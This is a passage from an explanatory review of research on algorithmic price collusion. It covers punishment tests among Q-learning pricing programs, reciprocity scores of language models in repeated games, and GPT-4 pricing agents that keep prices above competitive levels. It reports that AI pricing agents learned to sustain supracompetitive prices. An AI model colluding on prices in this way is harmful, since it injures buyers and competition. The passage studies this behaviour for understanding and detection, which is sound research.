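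A direct test would have the same people play three games in varying order: a neutral dilemma, the same dilemma described as price setting, and a market with the same price-setting description but a full range of prices. Comparing each person's choices in the two dilemmas would isolate the effect of the wording, and comparing the price-setting dilemma with the market would isolate the effect of the extra prices.

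## Testing for punishment among learning pricing algorithms

People bring ideas about fairness and competition to an experiment, so it is hard to tell where their willingness to punish comes from. A pricing program that learns by trial and error starts without such ideas. Researchers can also read its whole strategy, rerun it from the same point as often as they like, and make it cut its price when it otherwise wouldn't.

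### How Q-learning works

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a method that the computer scientist Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation, such as the prices it and its rival charged in the last period, and a column for each price it could charge now. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing the best prices afterwards.

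In each period, the program follows four steps:

1. It finds the row for the last period's prices.
2. It charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, or sometimes experiments with a random price.
3. It observes its profit and the rival's price, which tells it which row comes next.
4. It updates the estimate for the price it has just charged and leaves all the others alone.

The update formula is

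new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × highest estimate in the next row)

where δ is the discount factor and α, the learning rate, is the weight on the latest experience. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is 5.00, the profit is 0.30 and the highest estimate in the next row is 5.20. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04.

A program can learn to avoid punishment even though the formula contains no rule about it. Suppose the rival charges a low price whenever the program undercuts it. The program then earns little in the rows that follow a cut, so the estimates in those rows fall. Each time the program tries the cut again, the last term of the formula passes part of that fall on to the estimate for cutting. Eventually the high price may have the best estimate in its row, even though a cut would earn more in the current period.

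### Two programs in one market

Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learning programs compete in a two-firm version of Lee's market. Each firm earned 0.223 per period at the competitive price of about 1.47 and 0.338 at the monopoly price of about 1.93. The programs could choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97, had a discount factor of 0.95 and remembered only the previous period's prices. Each program's table therefore had 15 × 15 = 225 rows of 15 estimates, or 3,375 estimates in all.

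At first the programs chose prices at random, and they experimented less over time. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the chance of a random price was still 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and fell to about 2 per cent after a million. A session ended once neither program's preferred price had changed in any row for 100,000 periods. Sessions lasted between 400,000 periods and several million, depending on how much the programs experimented. If the programs set new prices every five minutes, a session of 850,000 periods would last eight years.

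In the closely studied setting, the collusion index averaged 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. This decline is probably slower than among human sellers.

High profits could still have come from a failure to learn. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak had found that Q-learning programs restricted output, and so raised prices, even more when they had no memory and counted only current profits. Such programs can't be responding to threats. Calvano and colleagues ran the same checks on their own programs. Without memory, the programs priced almost competitively. With a discount factor of 0.35, slightly too low for grim trigger to sustain the monopoly price, the profit index fell to 0.16. The coarse set of prices alone could account for about 0.12 of that. The index rose a little at still lower discount factors, which theory doesn't predict, but it stayed small.

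### Forcing a price cut

The main evidence came from a forced-deviation test. After two programs had settled, Calvano and colleagues made one of them cut its price for one period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The rival kept following its learned strategy, and the program that had cut its price returned to its own learned strategy in the next period. The table shows a typical case, with profits calculated from the demand formula.

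| Period | Price of the program that cuts | Rival's price | Profit of the program that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| Forced cut | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| Next period | about 1.55 | about 1.54 | 0.25 |
| Five to seven periods later | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |

The cut gains about 0.03, but the first period of the price war alone costs about 0.07. More than 95 per cent of the price cuts that Calvano and colleagues tried were unprofitable, and a typical cut lowered discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent.

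They regarded this as the mark of collusion because the rival's response makes the price cut unprofitable, so the high prices don't just reflect a failure to find a profitable cut. Some details also look more like punishment than a disturbance dying away. After a small forced cut, both programs went even lower in the next period before raising their prices again, whereas prices that were merely settling down would be expected to rise straight away. The program that had cut also lowered its price in the next period even though its rival's last price was still high, as if its strategy already accounted for the price war. Profits tended to be higher in settings where the rival's response was harsher, with a correlation of 0.76.

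The programs never learned grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that random experiments would soon have set off the punishment and trapped both programs at low prices. A strategy had to restore cooperation after a punishment to last through the learning period.

### Price wars after a price rise

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that forcing a program to raise its price also led to price wars. A cartel has no reason to punish a member for charging more, because a higher price sends customers to the other members. Some programs settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from those.

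Both findings weaken the comparison with human cartels. If programs punish departures from whatever prices they have reached, their responses may have little to do with protecting profit. The findings are still consistent with the theory of repeated games. Grim trigger, read literally, punishes any departure from the agreed price, including a rise, and the folk theorem allows equilibria in which sellers earn less than they would under competition.

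A prisoner's dilemma could not have produced this evidence. When both players are cooperating, a player can deviate only by defecting, so an agent that punishes defection looks the same as one that punishes any change.

### The same pattern without an equilibrium

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) showed in *Artificial Collusion* that a pair of strategies can pass the forced-deviation test without forming an equilibrium. Suppose two firms can each charge only a high or a low price. Both charge the low price if firm 1 alone undercut in the previous period, and the high price otherwise. If a researcher forces firm 1 to cut its price, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. With the profits from Calvano and colleagues' market, firm 1 loses by cutting if the discount factor is above 0.27.

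But firm 2 could undercut in every period and firm 1 would never respond. Firm 2 is therefore missing an easy profit, and the price stays high partly because of that mistake. A researcher would discover this by also forcing firm 2 to cut its price, so a sound test should force each seller to cut in turn.

To see how often learning programs end up in such arrangements, den Boer and colleagues ran the two-price version 1,000 times. With so few prices, they could check every strategy pair exactly. About 43 per cent of runs ended with both programs using win-stay, lose-shift or both using grim trigger, the only equilibria that reward high prices and punish cuts. About 4 per cent ended in permanent low prices, and 53 per cent didn't end in an equilibrium. Yet both programs charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, so many of the high prices weren't sustained by an equilibrium. The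 result may not carry over to 15 prices, where the programs have more ways to respond.

Den Boer and colleagues also objected that Calvano and colleagues mostly reported averages, which could hide sessions in which the rival didn't respond. The original finding has held up on this point. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs and counted each response individually. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier prices or price cycle, after 4.7 periods on average.

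The long training period is a more serious weakness. The programs choose prices almost entirely at random for the first 165 periods, but with a discount factor of 0.95, profits after that make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total they are supposed to maximise. A firm that changes its prices often should have a discount factor much closer to 1, which would give later profits more weight. But in the two-price version, collusive equilibria disappeared as the discount factor approached 1.

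A rival could also use a different program. Den Boer and colleagues matched Q-learning with Exp3, a standard learning method with a performance guarantee against any opponent. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners each scored 0.49 on an index like the collusion index but based on discounted profit from the start of learning. When one firm switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner scored 0.26. These scores depend on the range of available prices as well as the programs' behaviour, but a firm using Q-learning has a clear incentive to switch.

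The 2026 *Management Science* version of *Artificial Collusion* accepts that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales that don't matter to the firm. It also argues that starting the same program at the same time with the same settings would take so much coordination that two firms might need an explicit cartel agreement.

Calvano and colleagues had suggested that firms could train their programs in a simulation first. They tested part of this idea by giving trained programs new partners. The collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, but as the programs adapted it rose again in less than a tenth of the original training time. Simulated training could therefore speed up learning, but the new pairs still needed thousands of periods in the market to recover.

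### Programs that punish themselves

If collusion depends on responding to a rival's price cut, a regulator might try to prevent it by hiding rivals' prices from pricing programs. The economist Joseph Harrington had suggested that this would be the right rule in a market as simple as the one Calvano and colleagues used. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) tested the rule by letting each program base its price only on its own past prices.

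The programs still learned to keep prices high. After departing from the high price, a program punished itself, even though its rival couldn't have seen the cut. A forced-deviation test might therefore find a price drop and gradual recovery even though the rival's strategy contained no threat. A manager who overrode the program to cut the price for one period and then restored the high price would keep the whole gain.

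The standard test has a milder form of the same problem. In the typical case above, the program that cut its price charged a low price again in the next period, so part of its loss may come from its own learned response, which a cleverer seller could change.

Courthoud instead retrained one program while keeping its rivals' strategies fixed. The retrained program learned to exploit the others if they had all been colluding, but found no better strategy if they had been competing. Regulators usually can't keep rivals' strategies fixed in a real market, so Courthoud also developed a version that retrains a program on its own recent data.

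This method fits poorly with the economists' definition of collusion. Calvano and colleagues take an unprofitable price cut as the sign of collusion, while Courthoud looks for a retrained program that finds a profitable deviation. The same pair of programs can show both signs if a single cut loses money but a longer plan makes a profit. Courthoud's method may be a good way to find high prices that competition would have removed, but it can't show that a threat kept them high.

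### Genuine and spurious collusion

Other researchers had meanwhile found high prices among programs that could not punish each other. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, for example, found them among programs without memory and programs designed to maximize only current profit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, responded by distinguishing genuine from spurious collusion. In genuine collusion, a program keeps its price high because its rival would punish a cut. In spurious collusion, it does so because it has not learned that a cut would raise its profit.

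They traced the difference to how the programs experiment. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had used optimistic starting values, so every estimate of what a price will earn begins far too high. Whenever a program tries a price, it earns less than estimated and lowers that estimate, so another price looks better and it tries that next. Once the estimates match what the program has experienced, it stops exploring, even if its rival has changed its behaviour and a price that once did badly would now do well. Calvano and colleagues' programs instead started with neutral estimates and experimented at random.

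The reply compared the two methods in a market with identical goods, a unit cost of 1 and buyers willing to pay up to 2.

| Programs | Random experiments | Optimistic starting values |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Prices close to cost | Prices well above cost |
| Memory, but almost no weight on the future | Prices close to cost | High prices |
| Memory and enough weight on the future | More than 80% of monopoly profit | High prices |

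In the first two rows, no threat can sustain a high price. Only the programs that experimented at random priced competitively there, and only their prices rose as they became more patient. Consistent with this, programs that had experimented at random punished forced price cuts, while optimistic programs without memory or patience did not.

This is good evidence that Q-learning does not always produce high prices by mistake. It doesn't prove that every high price among patient, randomly experimenting programs reflects genuine collusion. A pair of programs could price competitively when threats are impossible and still miss some profitable deviations when threats are possible. Calvano and colleagues also argued that programs that punish price rises can still be colluding genuinely, because grim trigger punishes price rises too, but they called the behaviour puzzling.

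### Deviations that last longer than one period

Checking single deviations establishes subgame perfection only if the researcher checks them at every point the game could reach. A test that starts only from the settled prices can miss a profitable plan in which a seller cuts its price, steers the rival through the price war, and then cuts again.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked for such plans by fixing each program's strategy after training and calculating the best response to it. A single forced price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, close to the original result. But the best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and both programs were already playing a best response in only one pair.

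This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 study, in which about half the sessions reached a Nash equilibrium and programs lost only about 0.2 per cent on average by not playing their best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier figure covers only single price changes. Differences in training may explain part of the gap. When they retrained five pairs under a stopping rule like the 2020 study's, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 per cent, though five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

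They also repeated Epivent and Lambin's test. When one program raised its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average. The return to high prices was weak evidence as well. In 914 pairs, the programs went back to the same prices or cycle from every possible starting point. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92 per cent of sessions and had taken it as a sign of robust cooperation. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables with random numbers, prices still returned to their earlier level in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for trained programs.

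When programs were paired with new partners and could no longer learn, prices fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. Most of what a program had learned was therefore useful only with the partner it had trained with. In another test, 77 per cent of programs undercut a grim-trigger player within four periods. This is weaker evidence against punishment, because the programs may not have settled on the price they started from and could no longer learn from the response.

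Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that there is no punishment mechanism, only a pair of strategies that returns to its usual prices after any disturbance. That seems too strong for the simplest price cuts, which lose money because of how the strategies respond. That response could protect a high price by discouraging a rival program that tries one cut at a time, but an engineer with a copy of the strategy could probably exploit it.

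Other recent work suggests that learning programs can learn recognisable punishment strategies. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning firms end up playing grim trigger. The program in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) settled on a rule that punishes a deviation for one period. Possnig (2026), in *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion*, derives conditions under which more sophisticated programs learn particular equilibria. These conditions depend on both the market and what the programs can observe. It is uncertain how much this matters for real prices, since *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the research, finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning.

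### A checklist for a sound test

A researcher who wants to show that punishment holds up a high price should meet four requirements.

1. Force price rises as well as cuts. If the rival responds to both in the same way, it is reacting to change in general. Epivent and Lambin and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this, and their programs punished both. Calvano and colleagues' 2020 test covered cuts of many sizes but no rises.

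2. Show that the cut is unprofitable. The 2020 study and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did so for single cuts. The stricter version is to show that no plan of cuts pays. Den Boer and colleagues checked this for two prices, and less than half of their runs ended in a collusive equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked it for 15 prices, and all but one pair failed.

3. Show that the punishment depends on the rival's action. Courthoud's programs fail by design, because they can't see what the rival does. The 2020 programs pass in a narrow sense: the program that hadn't cut had kept its own price unchanged, so only the other's price could have triggered its response. But the response hardly varied with the size of the cut. At a starting price of 1.78, the rival lowered its price by about 13 per cent whether the cut was large or small.

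4. Show that the agent would lose by not punishing. The researcher could force a cut, make the rival keep its price high for another period, and compare the rival's discounted profit with what it earns by punishing. In the typical case above, a rival that stayed at 1.78 would earn about 0.20 in that period, compared with 0.25 if it joined the price war, but later periods could reverse the difference. Den Boer and colleagues' collusive equilibria meet this requirement because they checked the best move after every possible pair of prices. The 2020 programs came close without fully meeting it. They rarely played a subgame perfect equilibrium, but their average loss across all situations was below 2 per cent. This requirement matters most for agents that keep learning or decide afresh each period.

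## Measuring reciprocity in language models

Unlike a Q-learning program, a language model has no table of estimates to inspect, so researchers usually infer its strategy from its choices. They describe a game in words, list the moves so far and ask the model for its next move, then repeat this many times with different partners.

### Scoring a record of play

The reciprocity score is the agent's cooperation rate after its partner cooperated minus its rate after its partner defected. In the made-up record below, three agents face the same partner. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

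| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | D | C | D | D | C | D | C |
| Agent X | C | C | C | D | D | C | D | D | C | D |
| Agent Y | D | D | D | C | C | D | C | C | D | C |
| Agent Z | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |

All three agents cooperate in half the rounds. X plays tit-for-tat and scores 1. Y does the opposite of whatever its partner last did and scores −1. Z cooperates for five rounds and then stops, regardless of its partner. It happens to cooperate after two of the partner's four cooperative moves and two of its five defections, so it scores 0.1 without responding to anything. (The partner's tenth move doesn't count, because no round follows it.)

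A high score can also be misleading if researchers pool several games. Suppose an agent and its partner both cooperate throughout one game and both defect throughout another. The pooled score is 1, but both players may simply have repeated their own moves without reacting to each other. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), each of five models played ten-round dilemmas against itself. A model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. Most games did not exactly match any of four simple strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift.

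Partners that move at random avoid this problem, because their moves don't depend on the agent's. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) used such partners to test Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. When conditions discouraged cooperation, the models started by cooperating but then mostly defected, much as grim trigger would.

Researchers can also test for reciprocity by changing the agent's partners during the experiment, since a partner the agent won't meet again can't retaliate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner but only 29 per cent when partners were shuffled. Most of the models showed no such drop, so their cooperation can't have depended much on the threat of retaliation. A Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions, and a Phi model's cooperation rose from 28 to 50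 per cent with shuffled partners.

### Twenty-five models and four types

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. The reciprocity scores come from ten of the games. Four were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the other six included public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. The prompts labelled the options with neutral letters, listed all previous moves and gave the number of rounds, usually ten.

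Average cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size. The models differed much less in games where players gain by matching each other's choices, with success rates between 62 and 85 per cent. Affonso sorted the models into four main types by how they responded to their partners.

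| Type | Example | Cooperation after cooperation | Cooperation after defection | Reciprocity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 |

The supplement adds moderate and weak reciprocators for models that fall in between, such as GPT-4o Mini (0.49) and GPT-5.3 (0.32).

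The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is weak because it can depend on a few rounds. Both types cooperate more than 60 per cent of the time after cooperation. After defection, a grudge-holder cooperates less than 3 per cent of the time, while the limit for a strict reciprocator is 10 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, classed as a grudge-holder, cooperated in about 5 of the 181 rounds that followed a defection, and Claude Opus 4.5, classed as a strict reciprocator, did so in about 7 of 172.

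Affonso likens the grudge-holders to grim trigger and the strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat. But these two rates can't distinguish the strategies, because they differ only once the partner starts cooperating again. A better test is to pair the model with a partner that defects once and then cooperates for the rest of the game. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) ran this test on GPT-4, which defected in every round after the partner's single defection.

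Seven of the 25 models score above 0.67, the minimum for deterring a very patient partner from defecting in Axelrod's dilemma: four Claude models, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1. Comparing their scores with this minimum assumes that each model reacts in Axelrod's game as it does on average across all ten games. The minimum would be different in a market.

### What happens in the last round

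The prompts announced the number of rounds, so they also revealed when nobody could punish the models any more. According to Affonso, 10 to 20 per cent of people typically cooperate in the final round of such games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
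| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Affonso suggests that the Claude models that kept cooperating value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not have applied the reasoning that makes defection the best last move. Gemini 3 Pro scored nearly as high as Claude Opus 4.6 (0.75 compared with 0.88) but seems to have cooperated for a different reason. It behaved more like the self-interested players in repeated-game theory, who cooperate only while a later round gives them something to lose.

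Some scores are also lower because the agents know which round is last. Only nine rounds count, because the first has no previous move to respond to. An agent that returned cooperation in every round but the last, when it defected, would cooperate about 89 per cent of the time after cooperation instead of 100. Part of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 therefore probably reflects defection in the last round rather than weaker reciprocity before it.

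### Changes between model versions

Affonso found large changes between generations, in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google.

| Model | Cooperation rate | Reciprocity score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 0.83 |

GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated less than GPT-4o Mini but reciprocated more, because it cooperated after only 6 per cent of defections, compared with 18 per cent for the older model. Among OpenAI's larger models, the cooperation rate fell from 54 per cent in GPT-4.1 to 23 per cent in GPT-5.3, then rose to 48 per cent in GPT-5.4. A company that replaces an agent with a newer version can't assume that the new one will treat its partners the same way.

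Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable, because Affonso gave them different partners. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials of each pairing in each game. Nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative, since Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated much more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But Opus's partners cooperated in 72 per cent of the scored rounds, and Haiku's in only 50 per cent. If Haiku had cooperated at the same rates after each partner move but faced Opus's mix of moves, the gap between the two models would have shrunk by almost half. Haiku may have caused some of the difference in how often partners cooperated, though, because many of them responded to its moves.

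Affonso also planned to vary the cover story, the agent's stated goal and its personality, but did not run these conditions at scale, so the scores describe behaviour under neutral wording. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

Even the units of the payoffs can affect how often a model cooperates. Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff in a dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the players' incentives unchanged. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate varied between 27 and 91 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's varied only between 37 and 45 per cent. A score from a single payoff table may therefore poorly predict how some models would behave when the same game is in cents or thousands of dollars.

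### Reciprocity in a mixed population

An agent's results also depend on who else is playing. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which 24 agents played one another in five phases, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. The language models nearly always survived. OpenAI's models were very cooperative, which worked badly against hostile opponents. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated all but one of its rivals. Claude 3 Haiku forgave readily but still did better than OpenAI's model when they met.

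Affonso's scores may explain OpenAI's losses. GPT-4o Mini, which played in several of these tournaments, scores 0.49, low enough that defecting against it remains profitable. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each main tournament only once, so luck may have decided some of the eliminations.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repetition with other ways of sustaining cooperation. They told each of six models to maximise its own points in four dilemmas. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

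| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single round | 7 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59 |
| New partners, with a record of their past games | 32 |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' records too | 23 |
| A mediator that can play on the models' behalf | 70 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80 |

In theory, all of these arrangements except the single round can sustain full cooperation. Contracts, the most successful arrangement, resemble the compensation schemes of the lysine and citric acid cartels. Tewolde and colleagues warn that collusion is a form of cooperation that can harm everyone else.

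The results for repeated play varied greatly between the four games. The last column below gives the minimum discount factor for grim trigger, calculated from the payoffs. The researchers used 0.8, which is high enough in every game.

| Game | Average payoff with repetition | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 89 | 0.63 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 77 | 0.50 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 36 | 0.25 |
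| Public goods game, three players | 33 | 0.50 |

In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. Cooperation should be easiest to sustain in this game, but the models did much worse than in the prisoner's dilemma, partly because GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often undercut in the first round and so never started cooperating.

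Payoffs also depended on the mix of models. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the better-scoring models gradually replaced the others, the average payoff in the repeated traveller's dilemma rose from 36 to 100. So some of the models could sustain the highest price with suitable partners, though the original group mostly failed to.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that reason at length before answering see the benefits of long-term cooperation. Groups of seven agents played a public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the seven agents, so an agent gained most by contributing nothing while the others contributed.

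OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and gave 5 or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions. Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason at length before deciding, contributed 18.7 on average, slightly more than people did in a similar experiment. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, rarely free-rode at its low and medium reasoning settings.

Later results suggest that reasoning matters less. In CoopEval's single-round games, newer models defected with or without it. In Affonso's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40 per cent of the time either way, and DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its standard one.

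Llama 3.3 70B behaved very differently depending on the test. It was the most generous model in the public goods game, but in Affonso's games it cooperated only 20 per cent of the time and was the only anti-reciprocator.

### Detection, severity and the cost of punishing

Affonso's prompts listed every past move correctly, so a model's score is weak evidence of whether it could detect a hidden defection. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) had opponents switch strategy mid-game. The models adjusted within a few rounds, but they too could see the moves they were responding to.

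Even with a clear record, a model can misjudge why its partner defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros quote Gemini's explanation for defecting in the fourth round of one match, which was that its opponent had defected twice and cooperated once and seemed likely to defect again. The opponent was generous tit-for-tat, which defects only in response to a defection. So Gemini must have defected in both of the first two rounds, and it mistook the punishment for hostility.

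Models in CoopEval cooperated less when they were given fuller records, which showed whom a player had been facing when it defected, even though this information could have helped them recognise a justified punishment. This is another reason to doubt that models can tell punishment from aggression, although the extra text may just have confused them.

A two-move game also can't measure how severe retaliation is. Suppose you cut your price from 5 to 4 for one round of the traveller's dilemma and then go back to 5. If your rival answers with 4, you earn 2 and it earns 6. If it answers with 2, you earn nothing and it earns 4. A score that counts only a price of 5 as cooperation would record both answers as defection, although the second punishes you more and earns your rival 2 points less.

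In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, retaliating never lowers a player's payoff in that round. A model can therefore score close to 1 without showing that it would give up profit to punish someone. A seller in one of Abreu's short price wars would have to do that by selling below cost.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did make agents spend tokens to punish. In each round, agents could join a group whose members could spend one token either to take three tokens from another member or to give another member one token. They could keep any tokens they didn't spend. People in a similar experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while the models' ratios ranged from 0 to 0.88. The models may have been reluctant to punish, but some also had little reason to, such as those in Llama's groups, where nobody free-rode. The highest ratio came from a single run of o3-mini at its highest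 reasoning setting.

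## Fear of price wars among language-model pricing agents

A seller that expects a price cut to start a price war may never cut its price, so the expectation alone can keep prices high without anyone learning whether a rival would retaliate. Such expectations are easier to study in language models than in Q-learning programs because language models write out reasons for their prices. "Fear" here means only that an agent's text warns of a price war and its price stays high, whether or not the agent feels anything.

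### The same market under two prompts

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which they last revised in August 2026, let pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in the two-firm market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The competitive price there is 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period an agent saw:

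- its cost per unit and a price above which nobody would buy
- both firms' prices, and its own sales and profits, for up to 100 past periods
- the plans and insights it had written for itself one period earlier

The agents did not see the demand formula, could not send messages and were not told that their rival was a program. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so they relied on their notes from one period to the next. When GPT-4 was the only seller, it found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them each period.

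Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies. The profit prompt also told the agent not to take actions "which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt allowed "risky or aggressive options" and stated that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales.

Over the last 50 periods of 21 runs with each prompt, pairs of agents with either prompt charged more than the competitive price. Pairs with the undercutting prompt averaged 1.69, and their profits give a collusion index of about 0.55. Pairs with the profit prompt charged significantly more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their total profits came close to the monopoly level. The reminder about undercutting gave the agents no new information, since agents with the profit prompt also answered "yes" all 20 times when asked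 whether a lower price would sell more. But the prompts differ in several phrases, so the experiment can't show which phrases affected prices.

In mixed pairs, the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less than its rival and earned more. The agent with the profit prompt charged less than it did against another agent with the same prompt, but not by enough to close the gap in profit.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the profit prompt another 21 times with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, with a collusion index of about 0.43. Prices were still high after two years of progress in the models, but they did not repeat their tests of what causes the high prices.

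### Putting a price war into an agent's notes

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues classified 221 of those as closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60 per cent of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt, the ones that charged more.

A model can write a sensible reason for a price that something else determined, so this pattern doesn't show that the thought of a price war affected any price. Fish and colleagues tested that with a method they call implantation:

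1. They returned a finished run to the start of one of periods 2 to 13.
2. They replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence, such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war".
3. They erased the agent's insights, in case these contradicted the new plan.
4. They asked for a price and compared it with the price the agent had originally set in that period.

Three such sentences, 42 runs, two agents and 12 periods gave 3,024 comparisons. The researchers did the same with four sentences about undercutting the competitor.

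| Implanted plan | Average change in price | Runs with the profit prompt | Runs with the undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

The rise of 0.039 is about 9 per cent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Each kind of plan had a larger effect on agents whose prompt favoured the opposite approach. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the profit prompt already inclines agents to avoid price wars.

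Erasing the insights could account for part of the price change in either experiment. But it can't explain the gap of 0.077 between the two results, because the researchers erased the insights in both experiments and prices moved in opposite directions.

The implantation test therefore shows that what an agent reads in its notes affects its next price. It is weaker evidence that agents fear price wars, because the implanted sentences are instructions as well as warnings, and an agent told to avoid drastic price drops may just be obeying. To separate fear from obedience, a researcher could implant the same instruction with an irrelevant reason, such as the cost of printing new labels, or implant the belief that the rival matches every cut without saying what to do about it. The test also covers only the first 13 periods, when agents are still trying out prices, whereas the high prices that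 need explaining come from the last 50.

In another of the researchers' experiments, the agents' plans discussed price wars more often but prices did not rise, which is a reason not to read too much into the plans' text. The researchers changed the undercutting prompt to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The plans became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, but the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685.

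Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared the stated reasons of nine models with their behaviour. They used a separate language model to extract the agents' causal claims, such as that a rival's price influenced their own, and checked these against the price records by testing whether past values of one quantity helped predict another. The most collusive model openly stated its intent to cooperate but described the influences on its prices poorly. With three sellers, GPT-5's text perfectly matched the actual pattern of influence between firms, yet it still charged more than the competitive price, so an accurate explanation doesn't show that an agent is competing.

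### What the price record shows

Fish and colleagues also looked for signs of retaliation in the prices themselves. For periods 101 to 300, they estimated

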